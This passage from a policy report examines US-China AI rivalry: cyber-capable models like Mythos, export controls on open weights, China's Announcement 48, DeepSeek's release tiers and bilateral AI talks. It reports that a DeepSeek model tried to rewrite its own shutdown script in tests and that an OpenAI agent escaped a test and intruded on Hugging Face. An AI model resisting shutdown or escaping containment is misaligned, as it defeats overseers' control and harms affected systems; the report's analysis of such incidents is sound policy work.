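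Firms with access disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than the Chinese trend would predict. They had averaged 29 a month each before the launch, and the estimate implies about 36 more. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The most direct evidence that the model was responsible is that the firms' own staff found 32 of the published flaws per firm each month, up from about 4. Vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

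The increase was only about 40 per cent when compared with 26 other large non-Chinese firms, but that comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The shorter period may explain some of the difference, since the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at roughly 27 and 68 per cent.

The evidence on attacks is weaker. Attackers had exploited 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Mosk calls the fall suggestive because only 13 firms had access, so the estimate may look more precise than it is. The number of exploited flaws didn't change. The firms were mostly removing flaws that attackers hadn't yet used, which should help in future but hasn't clearly reduced attacks so far. The data also don't show whether customers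 installed the fixes.

Chinese firms didn't necessarily become less secure in absolute terms. Chinese users of Windows or open-source software receive the same fixes as everyone else. Outside researchers who had worked only on the American firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch and more elsewhere. There is thin evidence that some of that extra work went into Chinese products.

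The flaws that the firms haven't disclosed should worry Beijing more. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still secret, while the study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. A Chinese official can't tell whether American intelligence agencies have seen the undisclosed flaws. Mosk has no evidence that they have. American officials have a similar reason for suspicion. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days.

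### How exclusion looked from Beijing

Chinese reactions suggest that withholding a model can create insecurity. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, complained that American organisations could scan China's weaknesses with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that Chinese defenders couldn't even see. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and wanted a Chinese equivalent as a deterrent. Zhou's company would benefit from such a programme, but in August Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, described a similar private concern among Chinese officials that the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon.

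In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He didn't claim that anyone had used them against China. He also criticised "closed-source ecosystems".

Publishing Mythos would have answered only part of this complaint, because Chen also worried that such models make attacks cheaper, and publication would have lowered the cost of attacks further.

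Concern about Mythos also strengthened the case in Beijing for keeping China's best models at home, according to The Straits Times. One country's decision to withhold a model can therefore encourage the other to do the same. Commey's model leaves out this kind of reaction.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests, so China has since gained something close to what Zhou wanted. If equal capability calms fears, Chinese officials should now sound less anxious about Mythos. It is too early to tell whether they do, and Anthropic has newer models.

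### Is a short lead safer?

The best argument for sharing models is that it removes the fear of a decisive lead. If both states have similar tools, neither can expect to disable the other's networks while keeping its own safe. The alarm in Beijing supports this, since Chen named two restricted American models rather than ones anyone can download. In the United States, dozens of security experts also protested after the June export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, saying the order had "taken the best models away" from defenders, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026).

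The best argument against sharing is that a lead gives a country time to act before its rival can match it. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company earns its money from closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Glasswing supports it: American firms repaired many serious flaws while no Chinese or open model was nearly as good at finding them. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started searching for flaws on the same day.

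It is harder to show that a short lead has reduced testing. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it in 2019, while Moonshot took eleven days with Kimi K3. If Moonshot had reserved those days for defenders, Commey's formula would give them only a 7 per cent chance of finishing first, assuming a six-month average wait for the adversary. But developers also test models before announcing them, so the interval doesn't measure all their testing. DeepSeek announced and published R1 on the same day, whereas Moonshot and MiniMax have since weakened their models' dangerous skills before release. Chinese developers have become more cautious as the gap has narrowed, which isn't what one would expect from a simple race to the bottom.

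There is also little evidence that Chinese open releases keep the American lead short. Anthropic blames distillation, which it says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, and considers the open weights much less relevant. Distillation also works on closed models. Stopping Chinese releases would lengthen the American lead over countries that depend on Kimi and Qwen, but Moonshot and Alibaba would still have their models.

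Publishing the best American models would make far more difference. Beijing would no longer have to fear a capability it couldn't examine or use for its own defence. But American developers would give up the months they have to repair software before others get the same tools, and Chinese developers could build on the weights immediately.

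## How do the two governments regulate release, and how does each read the other's rules?

No American rule requires a company to get permission before it publishes a model's weights, so Amazon could release Ergo, and Anthropic can keep Claude closed, without consulting the government. The few American controls on models have applied to closed ones. China is moving in nearly the opposite direction. Since October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has required companies to register certain AI technologies before transferring them abroad, but its draft rules don't restrict foreigners who use the same models online. Each government describes its own rules as self-protection, while analysts in the other country often see them as an attempt to gain an advantage.

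### American controls have mostly applied to closed models

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. It advised against restrictions for the time being and recommended collecting evidence in case the risks grew. The report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that rivals could use American open models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially", but said that publication could also strengthen ties with allies and developing countries. NTIA also expected that American policy, whether open or restrictive, might prompt some states to restrict open-source systems of their own.

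The best open-weight models now come from China, so the Chinese government, rather than the US government, has to ask whether Chinese companies are helping a rival's armed forces.

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The requirement applied worldwide but did not cover published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to post them for everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and by August 2026 nothing had replaced it, according to Cheung and Wang.

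Washington saw the AI diffusion rule as a way to keep valuable and possibly dangerous model weights from leaving the country. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) called it an abuse of export controls, while other Chinese institutions studied it as a guide to how the United States might act. The state think tank 赛迪智库 (CCID) published *人工智能扩散框架* ("AI Diffusion Framework", 2025), a translation for Chinese government departments, a few days after the United States rescinded the rule.

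Chinese legal scholars also noticed the exemption. Cheung and Wang quote a June 2026 article by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who argue that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, so Chinese models can spread worldwide in a way that the American system "finds hard to block". These scholars saw the exemption as an opportunity for China, though American officials had their own reasons for not restricting open research.

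The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised support for open models. It also called for tighter chip controls and for exporting American chips, models and standards to allies. Washington considered these aims consistent, but to Beijing the United States appeared to be offering its technology to everyone else while trying to slow China down.

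Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a US executive order, signed on 2 June 2026, that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models for which early testing matters most, because a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but not the copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

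Three days later President Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Fudan analysts see the order and the memorandum as part of a shift from deregulating the industry to integrating it with national security. An American official could reasonably say that the government needs to know which models can hack a hospital's computers before criminals find out. But a Chinese official who reads both documents might conclude that American agencies will see the best hacking tools early and be under orders to use them.

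### Why export law struggles with published weights

An export licence names a sender, a recipient and a destination, but a developer that posts weights online has no particular recipient, and anyone who downloads them can pass them on. American export regulations also generally exclude software and technology that are already public. This exclusion was meant to let scientists publish freely, but a company can also use it for the weights of a two-trillion-parameter model.

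Congress or the Commerce Department could try to require a licence before publication, but American developers might challenge it as a restraint on speech. A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software and the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his source code. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision.

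Weights might get less First Amendment protection than source code, because people write and read code to exchange ideas, while almost nobody can read weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

An American licence for publishing weights wouldn't apply to the developers of Kimi and DeepSeek, because they are in China.

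Controls on closed models are easier to enforce because the developer still decides who can use them. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a licence requirement covering any foreign person, even one inside the United States. It is debatable whether using a hosted model is an export, since the weights stay on the developer's server. But the order worked within days, and no order could cut off access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way.

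Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. The main candidates work quite differently once a model is public:

| Control | What it acts on | Effect after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to export weights | The developer | None on existing copies |
| Limits on who may use a hosted model | The developer's service | None on existing copies |
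| Testing before release | The developer | Too late to prevent copying |
| Controls on chips and rented computing | The hardware that trains and runs models | Large models stay harder to run, and new ones harder to train |
| Ban on use by government contractors | Buyers at home | Works where officials can check compliance |

Chips are the most promising of these because a buyer can't download them. On 16 November, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls with an interim rule on remote access to computing, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes in *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*. Such a rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to get around export controls by using chips in other countries. It does much less to hinder small military projects, such as the one at the PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s to run models it could already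 download.

Chip controls are the American measures that Beijing finds hardest to see as defensive. A rule against exporting hacking tools has an obvious protective purpose, whereas a chip can train a medical model as easily as a military one. Washington sees this dual use as the reason to control chips, since nobody can tell from a sale what the buyer will train.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

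When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the American debate shifted from exports to imports. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and others in Washington discussed requiring country-of-origin labels on models. A ban could protect American users from a backdoor and would protect American developers from cheap competition.

Many technology companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open models. It argues that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier, but concedes that a developer has no control over weights after release.

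Anthropic's chief executive also opposed a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his main fear is of an authoritarian government building more powerful models than America's and using them for military superiority or repression. That fear doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models or whether American businesses use them. Amodei was responding to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business, so he had reason to distance himself from the idea. His argument still holds, because a ban would stop an American start-up from using Kimi without depriving the PLA of anything.

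Amodei calls such bans "protectionist", which is similar to MOFCOM's complaint that Washington is defending a monopoly. If a ban went ahead, Chinese officials could easily find Americans to quote in support of that complaint.

Other American analysts worry more about third countries. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares Chinese open models to Huawei's telecoms business, in which customers get a cheap product and then depend on the supplier for everything that goes with it. In this view, free weights would lead to sales of Chinese cloud services and other products. The comparison is weaker for the weights themselves, because a customer can keep them and run them on another company's chips.

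In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) would rather the United States compete, and he wants Washington to make safer open models a national priority. He complained in late September that what to do about open models had received surprisingly little attention. Amazon released Ergo about two months later, but it is hard to tell from its benchmark results whether it is the safer kind of model he wanted.

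### Xi's speech and the debate in Beijing

China's leaders supported open technology long before the country had strong models to release. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out in Tech Policy Press that the government's 2017 AI plan used the phrase "open source and openness" when large language models hardly existed. The phrase then referred to open software and to sharing advances between sectors, and it has since come to include open weights.

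Xi Jinping used the phrase again at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The first of his four points was about openness and the second about risk and keeping AI "controllable", and he closed by urging better safeguards against loss of control. Some foreign observers still took the phrase as a promise to keep releasing models whatever the risk. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

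American analysts at CNAS reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), which points to Xi's call in the same speech for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They expect openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. They especially worry that if officials can't test reliably for dangerous abilities, they may approve the release of a model that should have stayed private, and the effects would spread worldwide.

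Xi's first point will reassure a foreign developer who depends on Qwen, but an American official who suspects that Beijing will one day keep its best models for itself can cite the second. For Chinese officials the two points do not conflict, because Xi has described security and development as conditions for each other since 2014.

MOFCOM had already begun to consider limits. In meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which Reuters reported in early July, it discussed options as drastic as barring the public release of the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang. The ministry was also considering limits on key training data and aimed to prevent Western acquisition, according to *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies*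 (2026), an AI-generated summary from the OECD's AI incident monitor. American officials had spent months accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, so they may not have expected Beijing to fear the same thing.

Scholars had been working on a compromise between free release and a ban. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would only have to file information with regulators.
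- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls.
- Core technology that bears on national security would stay closed, with limited exceptions under strict control.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would go further with a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make ingredients for a biological or chemical weapon, or help an outsider find flaws in computer systems. The second criterion would cover many useful models. For example, GLM-5.3 found thousands of software flaws in trials, and Z.ai advertised this as a benefit to defenders.

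These proposals had no legal force, but by late July they were reaching a wide audience. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiers to ordinary readers.

Beijing doesn't need a new law to stop a release. Webster notes that it can use legal or other means, so it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models will change Beijing's position, because the most capable models need expensive hardware and the Chinese internet is closely monitored, but he thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could change it.

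### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), which contains a draft for consultation and a separate requirement that took effect immediately.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), no one may export a prohibited technology, while exporting a restricted one requires a review. Public comment closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

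Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register in a MOFCOM system before it exports any of the listed technologies. The rule applies when the company transfers ownership, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. It also covers exports already under way. The company must report who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly how much it is worth.

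An open release fits this form badly, because a developer that posts weights on Hugging Face can't list the recipients. But an open licence does give foreigners permission to use the model, which is probably why companies have been registering their releases.

The draft covers only some models. According to press reports, its annex sets three criteria for large models: training with 10²⁶ operations, a size of 2 trillion weights, or a ranking test. The American diffusion rule also uses 10²⁶ operations, but that figure is common in proposed AI rules, so MOFCOM may not have copied it.

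Current Chinese models can meet the size test more easily than the compute test. Kimi K3 and MiniMax M4 would both qualify on size, since each has more than 2.7 trillion weights. But M4 uses only 66 billion of them at a time, so MiniMax would have to train it on about 250 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, several times more than most developers are thought to use. A company could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, and the ranking test may be meant to catch smaller models that perform just as well.

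How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how it leaves China. MOFCOM set out the main cases in a statement to reporters, MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
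| Offers the model abroad through an app or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not a technology export |
| Uses technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

MOFCOM describes the automatic licence as 即报即出, meaning roughly that the technology can be exported as soon as the company files. A Chinese developer could publish its weights openly almost automatically, but would need an ordinary licence to install them for one foreign bank. The American diffusion rule was also, oddly, stricter on private transfers than on open publication. Officials in both countries wanted to support open development without giving up control over private deals.

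The two governments differ most over hosted models. The American order of June 2026 treated access to Claude as an export even though the weights never moved. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) looks at whether restricted technology has moved from China to another country, so a foreigner's online use of a Chinese model does not count as an export.

The automatic licence applies only to restricted technology, so it matters for open models whether the catalogue lists a technology as restricted or prohibited. The draft would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws but prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. Many strong coding models can do some of both. If officials decided that a general model with good exploit-writing skills contained the prohibited technology, its developer couldn't publish it at all. Officials may have meant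 to prohibit only specialised tools, and MOFCOM says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators. Still, a cautious company would have a reason to weaken such skills before release, as Moonshot and MiniMax have done.

### How Announcement 48 looks from each side

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) says the changes don't target any country and that companies can still freely export the great majority of AI technologies. It says one reason for control is the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and defence systems, including by non-state actors. American officials cite similar risks when explaining their concerns about Claude and Kimi.

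The catalogue also helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced research results, according to Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). He says some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology. He doesn't name the United States, but the description fits Beijing's complaints about American chip controls.

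Foreign readers first noticed the competitive side of the draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as a move to limit transfers of tools Beijing considers vital to competing with Washington. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, Vivek Chilukuri sees a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

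American analysts can also read the catalogue as a sign of Chinese strength. When Beijing added battery technologies in 2025, CSET inferred that China was confident it led the world in them. An analyst could reason the same way about AI and become more worried about Chinese capability, although MOFCOM may only be guarding against misuse.

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian addressed whether policy had shifted. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports its argument that MOFCOM had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would, so the ministry's purpose was to draw a boundary. Yuyuan Tantian also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing.

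Foreign coverage described this as government permission. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported that the two companies had "won state approval". Announcement 48, however, describes only registration, and companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. MOFCOM may well do more than it discloses. But an American official who knows only the headline would assume that Beijing had examined each model and wanted it to spread, and might blame the Chinese government for anything the model did.

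Chinese businesses seem to have found the process reassuring. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some it hadn't yet released. One start-up founder told the news service that companies previously had to guess what was allowed, so many were cautious about foreign business. A clear rule can therefore lead to more releases even when it adds paperwork.

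The evidence so far supports MOFCOM's account. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, on 4 November, nineteen days after the announcement. Since Beijing could already stop releases informally, the draft gives officials less new power than the word "controls" suggests. But Chilukuri wrote only of a potential shift, which is reasonable because registration lets MOFCOM learn about a release in advance, and a small rule change would make an automatic licence discretionary.

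### The ban on exporting AI agents for defence

One proposed export ban is directly relevant to hidden military programmes. According to Global Times, the draft would ban the export of core technology from AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government affairs, and from large models trained on key sensitive national data.

Few governments would object on principle to China restricting the release of military AI. An AI agent trained on the PLA's plans could reveal them to anyone who had the weights. The United States also restricts exports of military software, and no American agency would publish the version of Claude it uses on classified data.

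For an American analyst, however, the ban would make the public record even less informative about the PLA. At present, the absence of published Chinese military agents might mean that the PLA has none worth publishing or that it keeps them secret. Under the ban, developers could not legally publish one, so analysts could infer nothing from the absence. The listing suggests that Beijing has such agents or expects to, but it doesn't show how many there are or how well they work.

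Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher quoted by Global Times, observes that the prohibition depends partly on what a model is for. That is sensible for a regulator who can ask the developer about its customers, but a foreign agency can't. The same base model could be used in both a hotel-booking agent and one that helps command drones, and DeepSeek could legally publish the base model while the military agent built on it stayed secret. The Chinese government would regard this as careful separation of civilian and military technology, while a suspicious American official would see a civilian release and a secret weapon with the same origin.

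### DeepSeek's own release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published rules for deciding which of its models to release openly. These company rules have no legal force, but they are more specific about safety than anything in Announcement 48. Approval to offer a model online no longer implies approval to publish its weights.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through a programming interface. It does so separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with average scores overall might still be dangerous in one area. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers:

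| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
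| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek also has to test the model without the filters that run on its own servers, since users who download it won't have them. About a week before the policy came out, the research organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails, against 12 per cent with them. Someone who tested only the online service would have seen the lower figure.

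The tiers are relative, so a model can become easier to publish without becoming any safer. Suppose the best open model scores 55 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 60, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and the extra conditions no longer apply. This follows the logic of Commey's model, in which withholding achieves little when an attacker can get something equivalent elsewhere. But it also lets the least careful publisher lower the standard for all the others.

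American companies affect the upper threshold in the same way. When OpenAI or Anthropic offers a better closed model, DeepSeek's models can be more capable before they reach L3. If the US government again cut off Chinese access to those closed models, as it did for a time in June, DeepSeek would have more trouble measuring the threshold.

The policy is easy to defend domestically, and American laboratories also hold back dangerous models. But ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek might offer overseas users its best models only as an online service. An American agency would then have to send its questions to a Chinese company instead of testing a private copy. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits and hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. If it withheld a model, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it did so because the model was dangerous, too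 profitable to give away or wanted by the state.

Outsiders can still check some of DeepSeek's reasoning under the policy. DeepSeek says each new model's documentation will list the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing. It also says it remains committed to open weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. If DeepSeek published a model that scored very well on hacking tests and barely explained why, foreign testers could download the weights and challenge the explanation.

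### Permissions that either government can withdraw

Each side tends to doubt the generous parts of the other's rules. Chilukuri focuses on the possibility that Beijing will close off release, despite its automatic licence. On the Chinese side, Fudan University warns that an apparent exemption from American chip controls for smaller companies and research institutions would probably come with demanding conditions, such as proof of the customer's source of funds and ultimate ownership.

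Each government has reason to be sceptical of the other's rules, because both have changed course quickly. Washington issued the diffusion rule and rescinded it within four months. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) discussed a possible ban on public release in July, then promised near-automatic licences for it in October. In Fearon's terms, neither government has tied its hands, because it would lose little by changing its rules again.

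MiniMax M4 could be an early test of China's promise to grant automatic licences without discretionary review. The model is large enough to meet the reported size threshold, and MiniMax plans to publish the weights within weeks. If it does so on time, foreign developers will have a little more reason to believe the promise. A delay would be harder to interpret, because MiniMax might be waiting for MOFCOM, carrying out more safety tests or running late.

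## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI, and could open models come next?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Two years earlier, their leaders had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has promised the other anything about releasing model weights, although some researchers think open models are the easiest place to start.

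### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the poor result on the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted from military AI to politics and trade.

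That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this wasn't a formal agreement. Each government thought the restraint was sensible for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Neither expected to gain by letting a machine launch its missiles, which helps explain why they could manage without inspections.

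The understanding is also narrow because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that detects incoming missiles or ranks targets could shape that decision without making it. A planned second round of talks never got onto the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

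### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi revived the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments described the results differently each time:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol on best practices, to keep models away from non-state actors | A government-to-government dialogue on AI |
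| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The September texts are the closest to each other, as both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. But according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention any agreement about the name. The name hardly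 matters, but the difference is a reason to be careful when only one government reports an agreement between the leaders.

The November result would be the most important of the three for military AI, but China's official account doesn't confirm it. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the result on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but contains nothing about military decisions. Beijing may well agree with Bessent's version, which is close to Xi's general position.

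Bessent's wording is ambiguous. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The broader version might rule out a missile defence system that fires by itself within seconds, while the narrower one might allow a drone to choose a single truck. Under either version, an officer who approved a computer's target list after a quick look would count as involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody outside the chain of command could easily check compliance, because a strike that an officer approved looks the same from a distance as one that a machine ordered.

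The next session of the AI dialogue was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, so it is unclear whether one took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

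The American government has been willing to talk but wary of limits on AI. On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

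### The incident channel and the OpenAI agent

Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and the leaders agreed to it five days later. Neither government has published a definition of an incident or a list of what each must report.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) makes the best case for such a channel. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a government may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. If it guesses wrong, it could retaliate for an accident. Xiao would begin with named contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis system later.

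Xiao's example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and was, in Xiao's words, "ultimately contained with assistance from" an open model made by Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff fought the attack with a Chinese open model, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. His account supports Xiao's main point. "Contained" may be too strong, though, because the best-documented use of the model was to analyse the attacker's recorded actions, which helps explain an intrusion but doesn't necessarily stop it.

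The case is better evidence for open release than for diplomacy, though Xiao takes it as evidence for international cooperation. The two governments didn't cooperate. Hugging Face used weights that anyone could download, and it needed no permission from Beijing or Washington.

It also shows how open weights could make an incident channel more useful. Suppose the agent had broken into a Chinese bank. A call from Washington to explain that a test had gone wrong might have prevented a crisis, but Chinese officials would have had to take the explanation on trust, because they can't run OpenAI's unreleased models. If an agent built on Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into an American bank, American testers could run the same weights with similar tools and see whether the model tends to break into systems unprompted. The results would make an accident seem either more plausible or less, though they wouldn't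 prove that nobody had ordered the attack.

### Does trust have to come before rules?

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, who made the optimistic case for cooperation on open models, argue that the two states can agree on standards without much trust because either can test published weights for itself. MacCarthy and Schonander want to build trust first, by having technical specialists from both governments meet often and compare how they test models and reduce risks. Limits on release might follow, but only after a gradual process restores "a minimum level of trust". Until then, each side would do what it thinks sensible without demanding anything in return.

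They also warn Washington against using the talks to push China away from open models. Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and the American government encourages open models at home. But MacCarthy and Schonander also quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would like agreements that constrain Chinese AI development in exchange for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

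Xiao shares the Brookings preference for small practical steps, but would put release practices on the agenda sooner. Xiao also criticises Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publicly setting out what it wants from the dialogue, which has left Americans to write much of the agenda.

The sharpest disagreement is over chips. Fudan University calls chip controls the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips out of the talks, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials did so in September. Xiao had asked both sides to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, but the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump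 and Xi met anyway, so the talks can survive some friction. Still, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the relationship.

Loke and Casper are right that the two governments need little trust to measure an open model. They need more trust to agree on what should happen when a model fails a test, because either government could use the result to justify a ban. Proposals that produce information without triggering restrictions therefore have the best chance of being adopted soon.

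### A technical working group and shared tests

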